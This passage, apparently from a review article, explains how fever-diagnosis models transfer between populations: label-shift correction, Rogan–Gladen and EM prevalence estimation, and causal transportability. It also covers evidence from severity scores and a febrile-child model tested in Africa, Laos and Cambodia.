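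With only two possible diagnoses, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. This doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the AUC stays the same. A clinic could make the same decisions by using the original probabilities and moving the threshold. For example, treating everyone whose corrected probability exceeds 50% is the same as treating everyone whose original probability exceeds 13.6%.

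Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, call this formula well known. They have in mind case-control studies, where researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people and therefore train the model at an artificial prior of 50%. The formula suits that design because the researchers choose people by diagnosis alone. Referral after a failed work-up, however, also depends on the patient's findings, so it can alter p(x | y).

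The correction is also large enough to magnify small errors in the model's output. Going from the Chongqing prior to 55.5% multiplies the odds of malaria by 656, so an output of 0.5% becomes 77% and an output of 0.1% becomes 40%. With only one malaria patient in the data, nobody could check whether the model's 0.5% should have been 0.1%.

### Estimating the prior by counting flagged patients

The formula needs the prior q(y), and a new clinic may have no reliable figure for it. A regional survey can mislead, as the 84.6% from Njombe did. Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to estimate q(y) from the clinic's own patients before anyone has diagnosed them.

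The simplest way is to count how many patients the model flags. These are the malaria patients it catches plus the others it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior).

Solving for the prior gives

prior = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a clinic finds that 50% of its patients have the invented finding, the estimated prior for malaria is (0.50 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 40%. Using the raw 50% as the prior would overstate malaria by a quarter. For this finding, the raw percentage is too high when the true share of patients with malaria is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%.

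*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) gives this formula, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The formula for the malaria-attributable share of fevers is a special case in which sensitivity is 100% and healthy carriers supply the false positives.

The Rogan-Gladen estimate can be very uncertain. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the estimator to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was measured in only 32 women without HIV.

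Some inputs produce impossible answers. If only 25% of patients had the invented finding, the estimated prior would be −10%. It is negative because at least 30% should have the finding even if nobody has malaria. Edwards and colleagues point out that such a result may mean the sensitivity and specificity do not apply to the population under study.

### The same method with many diagnoses

Machine-learning researchers use a version of this method for any number of diagnoses. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5%, and its users want to know the real rate. Their method, black-box shift estimation, has three steps:

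1. On labelled source patients whom the model has not seen, tabulate how often each output occurs together with each true diagnosis. This table is the confusion matrix, C.
2. On unlabelled target patients, record how often the model gives each output. Call this list of frequencies μ.
3. Solve C w = μ for w, the list of ratios q(y)/p(y).

The reasoning behind step 3 is that the model's output depends on the disease only through the findings, so if each disease produces the same findings as before, it also produces the same outputs. The model can be badly calibrated or often wrong, because the calculation uses the confusion matrix to account for its errors.

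Lipton and colleagues assume that label shift holds, that every diagnosis in the target population occurs in the source data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The last assumption fails if the model cannot distinguish two diagnoses, because counts of its outputs then cannot show how common each one is.

The Rogan–Gladen formula is also unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. If the finding's sensitivity were 35% instead of 80%, the denominator would be 0.05, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimated prior by 20 points. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, show that with few patients the error can become arbitrarily large. One of their motivating cases is diagnosing a disease in a country with poor infrastructure and little data. They pull the estimated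 ratios towards 1, which means no change, and pull harder when there are fewer patients. This makes the estimates more stable but introduces some bias, so a small clinic with a large shift would get too small a correction.

### Estimating the prior by repeated correction

Saerens and colleagues propose another approach, based on a general statistical method called expectation–maximisation (EM). It uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs:

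1. Start with the source prior.
2. Correct every target patient's probabilities for the current prior, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target patients. The average is the new prior.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prior stops changing.

Suppose the model from Lubango in September and October meets a clinic where half the patients have the finding.

| Round | Current prior | Probability with the finding | Probability without it | Average |
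| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.4% | 34.3% | 5.3% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 39.7% | 6.6% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 44.6% | 7.9% | 26.3% |
| Last | 40.0% | 64.0% | 16.0% | 40.0% |

The prior rises because the patients have the finding more often than a prior of 16.4% would predict. It stops at 40%, where the average of the corrected probabilities equals the prior used to calculate them. Each round makes the observed data more probable. Convergence is slow here because a single weak finding gives little information about each patient. In simulations by Saerens and colleagues with 20 measurements per case, EM needed at most five rounds and came closer to the true priors than the confusion-matrix method did.

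Both methods give 40% in this example because a yes-or-no finding contains no further information to use. When a model returns graded probabilities, EM can use the difference between a patient at 55% and one at 95%, which a simple count of flagged patients ignores. However, EM uses the model's outputs in place of the true p(y | x), as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes, so an overconfident model can bias the estimate. The same paper describes a "soft" confusion matrix, built from the probabilities rather than from the most likely diagnosis.

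### When frequencies change within age groups

Correcting only the overall prior assumes that one number per disease describes the change between populations. Malaria's relation to age differs between African surveys, and such a correction can miss this difference completely. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, give an example in which half the patients in each population are over 40. In the source population, 20% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones have a disease. In the target population, the shares are 10% and 50%. The overall frequency is 30% in both, so a method that estimates only the overall prior detects no change.

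If the disease were malaria and a younger patient had the invented finding, the source model would return 40%, while the right answer in the target population would be 23%. For an older patient, the figures would be 64% and 73%. The remedy has the same form as before, with the frequencies taken within each group z:

q(y | x, z) ∝ p(y | x, z) × q(y | z)/p(y | z).

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk use a version of EM to estimate q(y | z), the probability of disease y in age group z, from unlabelled patients. Their assumption is weaker than label shift, since the distribution of findings must stay the same between populations only among patients with the same disease and age group. This is an improvement for fever because clinics already record age.

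### What the source data do not contain

Reweighting cannot supply a disease that is missing from the source data. In EM, for example, a diagnosis that starts with a prior of zero gets a corrected probability of zero in every round, whatever the patients look like. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues state more generally that, without prior knowledge, there is no way to reason about a class that the source does not represent. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men, which no weighting can turn into a sample of both sexes.

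Developers can also use the ratios q(y)/p(y) as weights in retraining, so that each source patient counts for more or less than one person. The Chongqing series has only one malaria patient among its 527. To match the 32.4% of patients with malaria in Lubango, that patient would need a weight of 0.324 × 527, or about 171, and everyone else a weight of about 0.68. Nearly a third of the reweighted data would come from one person. If he had a cough, the model would learn to associate malaria with coughing. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) notes that very large weights can make the estimate of a model's error highly variable. The weight is also uncertain, because the true share of malaria among such patients could be as high as 1%, which would reduce the weight to about 32.

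A model's **output categories** also limit what can be carried over. Yan and colleagues wanted to predict broad types of cause, such as infection or tumour. Even if correcting the prior of "infection" for Angola gave an accurate probability of infection, that would not tell a nurse whether to give antimalarials. The correction would also be doubtful because the findings within "infection", as within "not malaria", depend on the mixture of diseases. Malaria made up 1 of 277 infections in Chongqing, but at least 36% of the patients with an identified infection in Lubango had it.

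Labels have to mean the same thing in p(y) and q(y). Among children under five in Lubango, 26.2% had parasites, but a rough calculation suggested that malaria caused the fever in only about 17%. For a child with the invented finding, the first prior gives a 49% probability of having parasites, and the second gives a 35% probability that malaria caused the fever. Neither figure is wrong. A careful developer would also re-estimate the sensitivity and specificity for whichever definition the clinic uses.

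Some findings may be unavailable at the target clinic. *High prevalence of malaria in a non-endemic setting among febrile episodes* reviewed a Madrid hospital's records of 328 patients with suspected malaria, 108 of whom had it, and found that low platelets and raised bilirubin were the laboratory results most characteristic of the disease. A health post without a laboratory can measure neither. If label shift holds for all the findings together, it also holds for any subset of them, so the developers can refit the model on the source data using only the findings that the health post can record. The model will be less accurate, but the correction will still be valid. Filling in normal values for the missing tests would make every patient seem less likely to have malaria.

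Even when both sites have a test, its results may mean different things at each. Lasko and colleagues point out that doctors often order a test because they suspect an abnormal value, so tested patients' results differ from those untested patients would have had. If the hospital measures everyone's platelets and the clinic measures only those of very ill patients, p(x | y) for the recorded values will differ between the sites, even though the disease affects platelets in the same way at both.

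### Malaria with and without immunity

Chow introduces label shift using two distant populations and argues that "geography does not alter the impact of disease on the human body". That may be roughly true for many diseases, but it is a poor approximation for malaria, because people in different places have different histories of infection.

The cleanest evidence comes from trials that give volunteers a fixed dose of parasites. In *Impact of Sickle Cell Trait and Naturally Acquired Immunity on Uncomplicated Malaria* (2017), Lell, Mordmüller and colleagues injected 25 healthy adults in Gabon with 3,200 *Plasmodium falciparum* parasites each, in the form that mosquitoes transmit. All five Europeans, who had little or no earlier exposure, developed both detectable parasites and symptoms. So did 6 of 11 Gabonese with lifelong exposure and normal haemoglobin, but only 1 of 9 with sickle cell trait,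 an inherited haemoglobin variant. The difference between the Europeans and the Gabonese with normal haemoglobin could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The time until parasites appeared on a smear is stronger evidence for immunity, averaging 16.9 days in these Gabonese and 12.6 days in the Europeans (p = 0.016). The trial may understate the difference in illness, because the doctors treated the Europeans at the first positive smear but generally waited for symptoms before treating the Gabonese.

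Kapulu, Njuguna and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and PCR monitoring in 161 semi-immune Kenyan adults*, gave the same dose to a much larger group. In earlier studies it had infected every volunteer from places without malaria. Of the 142 Kenyans in the analysis:

- 26 (18.3%) had a fever or related symptoms and needed treatment.
- 30 (21.1%) reached the parasite count at which the protocol required treatment.
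- 53 (37.3%) had parasites but met neither criterion.
- 33 (23.2%) never had a positive PCR test.

Volunteers from areas with more malaria generally controlled the parasites better, so the effect of the same infection can differ between parts of one country. The pattern also holds for *P. vivax*, another malaria parasite. *Plasmodium vivax Sporozoite Challenge in Malaria-Naïve and Semi-Immune Colombian Volunteers* reports fever in all the volunteers without earlier exposure and in 33% of those who were partly immune.

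These trials measure how often an infection makes someone ill, but patients at a fever clinic are already ill. Volunteers who carried parasites without symptoms would not have come to a clinic, or would have come with another illness and been counted as cases of incidental parasitaemia. For a fever model, it matters whether malaria looks different among patients who have symptoms, and records of imported malaria in Europe give more direct evidence on this. *Management of imported malaria in Europe* reports that adult migrants from endemic areas have milder illness, fewer parasites and shorter fevers than travellers.

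The records on severity mostly agree. *Influence of host factors and parasite biomass* covers 333 cases of *falciparum* malaria in France. The disease was severe in 41 of 66 travellers and expatriates (62%) and in 81 of 215 first-generation migrants (38%). But it was also severe in only 16 of 52 second-generation migrants (31%), although children born in Europe to migrant parents have no acquired immunity. Age, inherited traits or faster treatment may therefore explain part of the gap between travellers and migrants. The high shares in every group suggest that the French study recruited unusually ill patients. In *Imported malaria in Spain (2009–2016)*, about 5% of travellers and 2.2% of all 850 patients had severe malaria.

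Swedish data are better evidence for acquired immunity. *Severity of Plasmodium falciparum and Non-falciparum Malaria in Travelers and Migrants* reports that among African immigrants with *falciparum* malaria, the odds of severe disease rose with the number of years they had lived in Sweden. An inherited trait would not fade over those years as immunity does. *Quantification of the Proportion of Unfavorable Clinical Outcomes among Imported Malaria Patients* cites an estimate that after 10 to 15 years the risk is similar to that of someone who never had immunity. It also describes illness as more varied in partly immune patients, so a single p(x | malaria) would fit them less well.

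Almost all of this evidence concerns adults. Immunity builds up through repeated infection, so small children in Mozambique may resemble European travellers more closely than adults there do. A model trained on travellers could then do better on those children than on the adults.

HIV and earlier treatment can also affect the causes and course of a fever. HIV weakens the control of malaria and brings other infections that cause fever, and the Chongqing team excluded patients with a known infection. Earlier treatment is hard to account for because patients may not report it. Kapulu and colleagues excluded volunteers who reported recently taking antimalarials, yet found one such drug, lumefantrine, in the blood of 70 of 112 participants from one area. Across the whole study, twelve volunteers had enough lumefantrine in their blood to inhibit the parasite, and none of them needed treatment for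 malaria.

The effect on the estimated prior can be large. Suppose the invented finding is present in only 60% of malaria patients at the target clinic, because many of them are partly immune, and the true prior is 40%. The clinic will see the finding in 0.60 × 40% + 0.30 × 60% = 42% of its patients. Someone who still assumes a sensitivity of 80% will calculate (0.42 − 0.30)/0.50 and conclude that 24% have malaria. They could not detect the error from the 42% alone, because that share is also possible with a sensitivity of 80%. EM would also arrive at 24%.

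### Why unlabelled patients cannot show which shift occurred

The source population is again Lubango in September and October, where 38% of patients would have the finding. The clinic where 42% have it could be in any of several situations.

| What changed | Malaria in the clinic | Probability with the finding | Probability without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the mix of findings (covariate shift) | 17.5% | 34% | 5% |
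| Only the frequency of malaria (label shift) | 24% | 46% | 8% |
| Frequency, and the finding is less common in malaria (manifestation shift) | 40% | 57% | 28% |

Each row predicts that 42% of patients will have the finding, so recruiting more unlabelled patients, however many, would not show which row is right. The difference matters most for patients without the finding. A nurse who relied on the middle row would send them home believing they had an 8% chance of malaria, when the true figure could be 28%.

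Chow explains that unlabelled target patients contain no information about q(y | x), so every method has to assume something about how it relates to the source. Including many findings in the model helps a little, because it allows a partial test of label shift. Under label shift, the target patients' findings must fit some mixture of the source diseases, so label shift is false if no mixture fits. If one does fit, other explanations may fit as well. Covariate shift is compatible with any pattern of findings that the source data cover, because it does not restrict how common each finding is.

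Even if label shift holds, the prior may be impossible to determine. Lee and colleagues construct a case with three diagnoses and one finding that takes two values. The first value occurs in 1/5, 1/8 and 2/3 of patients with the respective diagnoses, and in 7/12 of the target population. Diagnosis frequencies of 18%, 0% and 82% produce this share, but so do 0%, 15% and 85%, because one observed share can't determine two unknown frequencies. They show that the prior can be identified under a condition which, for a finite list of diagnoses, requires the findings to take at least as many values as there are diagnoses. A fever model that covers twenty diseases would need at least five yes-or-no questions, because four give only 16 combinations of answers.

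A sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses can help researchers choose between competing estimates. Testing 100 of the clinic's patients for malaria would usually distinguish a frequency of 40% from one of 24%, but would often fail to distinguish 24% from 17.5%, because the standard error would be about four percentage points.

### What causal diagrams add

The remaining option is to use knowledge about why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) formalize this in *External Validity* and call it transportability. Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and they want to estimate the effect in New York, where residents are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the overall effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in each age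 group.

Suppose that the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency does not affect the outcome but is distributed differently in the two cities. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the age distributions match, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. If proficiency differs because age differs, the result needs adjustment. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, since nobody measured age. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

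A selection diagram represents what is known about how two populations differ. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a marker points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Variables without a marker are assumed to have the same mechanism in both, so if every variable has a marker, nothing can be carried from one population to the other. Applying a set of algebraic rules to the diagram then shows whether the target quantity can be computed, and which parts of it to measure in which population.

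For fever, a marker on infection alone means that people catch malaria more often in one place but respond to it in the same way. This is label shift, and the prior correction applies. If the populations also differ in immunity, i, the finding's frequency in malaria patients has to be rebuilt from its parts:

q(x | malaria) = Σ p(x | malaria, i) × q(i | malaria), summed over the levels of immunity.

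Suppose that 80% of non-immune malaria patients have the invented finding but only 50% of partly immune ones do, and that two-thirds of the target clinic's malaria patients are partly immune. The sensitivity there is 80% × 1/3 + 50% × 2/3 = 60%. Since 42% of all the clinic's patients have the finding, the estimated prior is (0.42 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.30) = 40%, which matches the true prior.

To use the formula, the developers would need source data that include partly immune malaria patients, but the Chongqing series has only one malaria patient. They would also need to find out how many of the clinic's malaria patients are partly immune, which requires confirmed diagnoses and a stand-in for immunity, such as age and years of residence. If a marker points directly at the finding, for instance because the two sites measure it differently, using the old sensitivity is not justified and the clinic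 has to measure its own.

Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems concern the effects of treatments, but the two researchers say their method can also help carry statistical findings from one observational study to another, which is closer to diagnosis. The method assumes that the analyst knows where the populations may differ. This is a demanding assumption, but the prior correction makes a stronger one, that only the disease frequencies differ, and does not show it in a diagram.

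Their paper deals with natural differences between populations and leaves differences in how people enter a sample to other work. Referral is a difference in how people enter a sample. If it depended only on which disease a patient had, the prior correction would handle it like a difference in region. But the early smears also make the malaria patients who reach the hospital an atypical group. To reconstruct how malaria looks at a first visit, a developer would need records of the patients whom the early tests removed, which are at the clinics that first diagnosed them.

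## How models built on patient records perform elsewhere

Developers in China and Japan have built diagnostic models for unexplained fever from the records of referral hospitals. *Exploring Fever of Unknown Origin Intelligent Diagnosis Based on Clinical Data* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) used records of visits to a large hospital in Beijing. Yan and colleagues fitted their model to the Chongqing series. *A Pathological Diagnosis Method for Fever of Unknown Origin* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used records from a university hospital in Xi'an, and *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model* (Nakamura, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) used records from one in Saga, Japan.

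| Model | Training and test data | Inputs | Output | Correct answers | Correct if always naming the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | 2,299 visits | basic data, laboratory results, text of the medical record | 4 groups of causes | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Chongqing | 373 patients | 18 items, such as age, symptoms and blood tests | 4 groups of causes | 75.8% | 74.3% |
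| Xi'an | 564 patients | 327 variables, including imaging and pathology | 16 diagnoses | 76.1% | 18.3% |
| Saga | 143 patients | 5 blood tests | infection or not | about 73% | 51.0% |

The last column shows the score of a program that uses no information about the patient. The 73% for Saga is calculated from the sensitivity and specificity at one of the thresholds that Nakamura and colleagues report. The model's AUC is 0.794.

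Yan and colleagues report their result as a micro-F1 score, which pools the counts for all categories before combining precision and recall. When every patient gets exactly one label, each error is a false positive for the predicted category and a false negative for the true one, so precision, recall and micro-F1 all equal the share of correct answers. The best of the five algorithms was right for about 283 of the 373 patients, while answering "infection" every time would have been right for 277. Three of the other four algorithms did worse than that. The score also does not show whether the model correctly classified any of the 31 patients with tumours.

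Nearly 90% of the febrile patients in Lubango, Angola, had an identified infection, so a program that always answers "infection" would score about 15 percentage points higher there than in Chongqing, without helping any patients. The Beijing model's second headline figure should also be compared with a constant answer. The model's top two answers included the right category in 96.2% of cases, but always naming infection and immune disease would have achieved 88.8%.

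None of the four papers tests its model on patients from outside the hospitals that supplied the training data, in Africa or anywhere else. None of the models includes malaria as a possible diagnosis. The Xi'an model comes closest, with 16 specific diagnoses, including kala-azar (visceral leishmaniasis). But Du and colleagues dropped every disease with fewer than six cases, and the list includes neither malaria nor tuberculosis, so the model would misdiagnose every malaria patient.

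The Saga model would probably classify most malaria correctly as infection. Nakamura and colleagues point out that malaria raises the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), whereas the model treats a high value as a sign of non-infectious disease. But an extra 500 units per litre of LDH raises the odds of non-infectious disease by only 11%. Malaria typically lowers platelets, which have much more weight in the model. A fall from 220,000 to 80,000 per microlitre cuts those odds by more than half. Ferritin, the other strong predictor, could increase the odds if malaria raises it.

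### Why the scores at home are probably too high

Lasko and colleagues divide the reasons for failure at a new site into experimental sources, which developers can control, and inherent sources, which come from how clinics produce data. One experimental source is overfitting, where a model learns patterns that occur in its training data only by chance. Such a model would also do worse on new patients at its own hospital. Lasko and colleagues think a noticeable part of the reported failures at new sites is unrecognised overfitting.

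Overfitting may have inflated the Saga model's AUC, because Nakamura and colleagues measured it on the same 143 patients they used to fit the model. As a control, they shuffled the diagnoses at random and refitted the model. The AUC was 0.569, although the true value for shuffled diagnoses is 0.5. The difference is small enough to be chance, but overfitting would also raise the AUC. Du and colleagues tried several versions of their model with 20 different shares of the input variables and reported the accuracy of the best combination, 76.1%. Accuracy with all the variables was 72.4%, so some of the gain may be due to chance, because they picked the best of many results.

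Another experimental source is an information leak, where the model receives information during development that it would not have in use. Lasko and colleagues give the example of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model whose developers first divided their data by image, so that one patient's images could be in both the training and the test set. The same kind of leak is possible in the Beijing data, because Jiang and colleagues counted two admissions of one patient as two samples and divided the samples at random. Their model also reads the text of the medical record, and they do not say whether they removed notes written after the diagnosis, which might name it. In Chongqing, Yan and colleagues chose the 18 inputs by comparing all 373 patients, including those they later used to test the model.

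Three of the teams also left out patients who never received a diagnosis: 1,372 of 3,671 eligible visits in Beijing (37%), 154 of 527 patients in Chongqing (29%) and 51 patients in Saga. Jiang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both expect lower accuracy in practice as a result. Du and colleagues say their model compares favourably with doctors, citing a misdiagnosis rate of one-third for doctors. This comparison is unfair to the doctors because the team scored the model against doctors' diagnoses. In their introduction, Du and colleagues cite the same source for the share of patients who remain undiagnosed.

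Lasko and colleagues' remaining example is a model that predicted something different from what its users needed to know. In 1997, researchers built a model of how likely pneumonia patients were to survive with hospital care, and hoped to use it to decide whom to send home. Patients with asthma did unusually well in the data because hospitals tended to admit them straight to intensive care, but at home they would have been in more danger than other patients.

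Unexplained-fever models are easy to misuse in a similar way. They estimate which group of causes is likely in a patient whose fever doctors have investigated but not yet explained, and whom they will eventually diagnose. But a nurse at a health post needs to know whether a child who became feverish yesterday should have antimalarials, referral or neither.

### Severity scores in Africa and Laos

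Researchers have tested unchanged models on febrile patients in Africa for a simpler task, predicting who will die. The models are scores a nurse can add up at the bedside. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) gives points for abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness. The quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA) uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness. Both come from high-income countries. Researchers derived the Universal Vital Assessment (UVA) from hospital patients in six sub-Saharan African countries, and it adds oxygen saturation and HIV status to the measures in MEWS.

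*Predicting mortality in febrile adults* (Lal, Luangraj and colleagues, 2024) compared the three scores in 2,797 patients aged 15 or over from the FIEBRE study's four sites. *Performance Assessment of the Universal Vital Assessment Score* (Bonnewell, Rubach and colleagues, 2021) compared them in 597 adults admitted to two hospitals in Moshi, Tanzania.

| Site | Died | HIV-positive | AUC of MEWS | AUC of qSOFA | AUC of UVA |
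| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laos | 6% | under 1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Malawi | 2% | 14% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Mozambique | 12% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Zimbabwe | 6% | 20% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Moshi, Tanzania | 9% | 33% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

MEWS and qSOFA were not much better than guessing in Zimbabwe, and HIV is a likely reason. Across the FIEBRE sites, 17% of patients with HIV died, compared with 3% of the others, so two patients with identical vital signs could face very different risks. HIV status would add little to a score developed where HIV is rare. When Lal and colleagues added it to the scores, the overall AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74 for MEWS and from 0.68 to 0.78 for qSOFA. UVA's AUC was still higher, at 0.82, so HIV explains much of the gap but not all of it.

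The evidence that a model works best on the continent where its developers built it is weaker than it looks. UVA did as well in Laos as at any African site, and worst in Mozambique. In Moshi, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, had an AUC of 0.81, and its difference from UVA's 0.85 could be due to chance. Bonnewell and colleagues also cite earlier tests of UVA within Africa, with AUCs of 0.90 among 187 patients in Gabon, 0.71 among 647 in Rwanda, and 0.54 in a group of mainly surgical intensive care patients in Malawi. AUCs varied far more within Africa than between Laos and the African sites, and the kind of patient seems to matter more than the continent.

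Patient mix also affects the AUC directly. The UVA score had an AUC of 0.82 in the FIEBRE data overall, but only 0.75 among inpatients and 0.76 among outpatients. The overall AUC is higher because 16% of inpatients died, compared with 1% of outpatients. Many of the pairs used to calculate it therefore match a very sick inpatient with a mildly ill outpatient, and these are easy to tell apart. Two hospitals can get different AUCs from the same score because one also recruits outpatients.

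Missing data add some uncertainty. Lal and colleagues enrolled 4,102 people and could analyse 68% of them. Assuming that everyone with an unknown outcome had survived hardly changed the results, while the extreme assumption that they had all died lowered UVA's AUC to 0.63. UVA remained the best of the three under both assumptions.

### A similar AUC can hide a useless threshold

UVA's results at a fixed threshold look very different in Moshi and at the FIEBRE sites, although its similar overall AUCs (0.85 and 0.82) suggest that the score carried over well.

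| Patients with a UVA score of 5 or more | Moshi | FIEBRE sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 100 of 597 | 100 of 2,797 |
| Share of them who died | 32% | 42% |
| Share of all deaths that the threshold caught | 58% | 23% |

Using a threshold of 5 to decide who needs close monitoring would identify more than half of the patients who died in Moshi but fewer than a quarter of those who died at the FIEBRE sites. A threshold of 3 at the FIEBRE sites would have worked about as well as 5 did in Moshi, with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 90%.

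Label shift alone cannot explain this, because it would have left sensitivity unchanged. The studies also differed in their patients and outcomes. The Moshi study enrolled only inpatients, while most FIEBRE patients were outpatients. Bonnewell and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, while Lal and colleagues counted deaths up to a follow-up visit about four weeks later. Only 73 of the 185 deaths Lal and colleagues counted occurred in hospital, and vital signs on the first day may be poor predictors of a death weeks after discharge. Measurement may also have contributed, because the FIEBRE teams recorded a simplified version of the Glasgow coma scale. They found altered consciousness in 3% of patients, compared with 18% in Moshi.

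The three scores give points rather than probabilities, so these studies do not measure calibration, but the deaths at each score show why it is dangerous to treat points as risks. A doctor who learned in Moshi that a score of 5 or more means a 32% risk of death would underestimate the risk at the FIEBRE sites and would also miss most of the patients who die.

### A model for febrile children, tested in Cambodia

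The most careful test of calibration comes from Asia. In *Predicting referral need for febrile children in low-resource community settings*, Chandna, Koshiaris and colleagues (2026) studied 3,405 children under five at seven hospitals. They fitted four models to data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, then tested them on the remaining 824 children, who were from Cambodia. The models predict whether a child will die or need organ support within two days, which happened to 36 of the Cambodian children. One model uses only signs that a health worker can see or count. The others add oxygen saturation, a blood marker called sTREM1, or both.

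Discrimination in Cambodia was excellent, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.98. These figures are weighted to represent a population in which about 0.3% of children become severely ill. All the severe cases were inpatients at recruitment, so most comparisons were between a severely ill child and a mildly ill one.

Calibration was worse. The team measured it with the calibration slope, which compares differences in predicted risk with differences in actual risk, both as log odds, and is ideally 1. The model with simple signs had a slope of 1.46, so if it gave one child ten times the odds of another, the actual odds were about 29 times as high. The other models' slopes ranged from 1.33 to 1.74. All four models underestimated the risk of the sickest children.

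This error did little harm to referral decisions, because the model would refer any child with a predicted risk above 2%, and the children whose risk it underestimated were well above that. But a hospital that used the same predictions to allocate a few intensive care beds could be misled. The more serious weakness was at low predicted risks, where the model with simple signs would have sent home a quarter of the children who became severely ill, although the World Health Organization's danger signs would have missed 45% of them. Adding oxygen saturation to the model reduced the share missed to 11%. These shares are imprecise because there were only 36 severe cases.

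Chandna and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to differences in how often children had signs such as persistent vomiting and convulsions. Their data also show which findings remained predictive in Cambodia.

| Finding | Other four countries, severe | Other four countries, not severe | Cambodia, severe | Cambodia, not severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostration | 45% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
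| Intractable vomiting | 41% | 23% | 6% | 10% |
| Breaths per minute, infants (median) | 60 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Heartbeats per minute, infants (median) | 170 | 153 | 177 | 157 |

Breathing and heart rates separated severe from mild illness almost equally well in both datasets. In Cambodia, prostration was a much weaker sign of severe illness, and vomiting was slightly associated with milder illness. One explanation is acquisition shift, since staff can count breaths but have to judge whether vomiting is intractable. Research assistants recorded the signs in this study using precise definitions, and routine staff would probably vary more. The severe illnesses may also have differed, because 92% of the severely ill children in Cambodia had a lower respiratory infection, compared with 55% elsewhere. A high proportion of these infections would make breathing rate a more useful sign of severe illness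 than vomiting in any hospital.

The result is encouraging but indirect evidence for Africa. The Cambodian hospital followed the same protocol as the others, so this was an easier test than applying the models to ordinary clinic records. Malaria was also uncommon among the children, and the team says the models still need testing where it is endemic.

### Blood markers where malaria is common

Doctors often want to know whether a fever is bacterial to decide whether to give antibiotics. In *Cross-sectional evaluation of host biomarkers for guiding antibiotic use*, Fernandez-Carballo, Atzeni and colleagues evaluated 18 blood markers for this purpose in 1,915 outpatients with mild illness in Brazil, Gabon and Malawi. They measured how much each marker's value as a predictor varied, but did not fit a model in one country and test it in another.

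Among patients without malaria, the AUC of the white blood cell count ranged from 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the country and on how strictly the team defined a bacterial infection. The highest values came from Brazil, but most of the protein markers had AUCs below 0.6 there and did somewhat better in Gabon and Malawi. Developers who chose inputs from the Brazilian data would therefore favour different markers from those who used the Malawian data. The AUCs for the white cell count may be slightly too high, since the experts who classified uncertain cases could see the counts. The team found similar AUCs in patients with laboratory-confirmed causes and thinks the bias was small.

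All the markers did worse in patients with malaria. *C-Reactive Protein for the Early Assessment of Non-Malarial Febrile Patients* suggests a reason for one widely used marker, C-reactive protein (CRP). It reports a median CRP of 8 mg/L in viral infections, 122 in bacterial infections and 97 in malaria. Suppose a hospital without malaria patients classifies any fever with a CRP above 38 mg/L as bacterial. By the study's quartiles, this rule would catch more than three-quarters of bacterial infections and misclassify fewer than a quarter of viral ones. If the hospital applied the same rule to malaria patients, it would classify about three-quarters of their fevers as bacterial.

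The rule fails because "not bacterial", like "not malaria", covers a different mixture of diseases in each place. Testing for malaria before CRP would solve most of the problem, but it would not help with a child who has both malaria parasites and pneumonia.

The sTREM1 marker improved the children's model in Cambodia, but Fernandez-Carballo and colleagues could not use their sTREM1 results because more than 95% of the values were at the limits of what their instrument could measure. A model that depends on this marker needs an assay with a suitable range, whatever the biology of the patients.

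Lasko and colleagues count such differences among the inherent sources of failure, along with differences in how common the causes of disease are. They expect inherent sources to drive many failures, but they know of no experiment that measures how much each kind of source contributes. They also say that developers working with hospital records commonly find that adding data from a second site to the training set restores performance there, but that performance at a third site can fall back almost to chance.

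### A count across 171 studies

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, looked for a general pattern in studies of medical AI that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. In the 171 studies with enough information on patients and performance, they compared the AI's accuracy with that of clinicians on the same cases.

| Where the test took place | AI | Clinicians | Difference |
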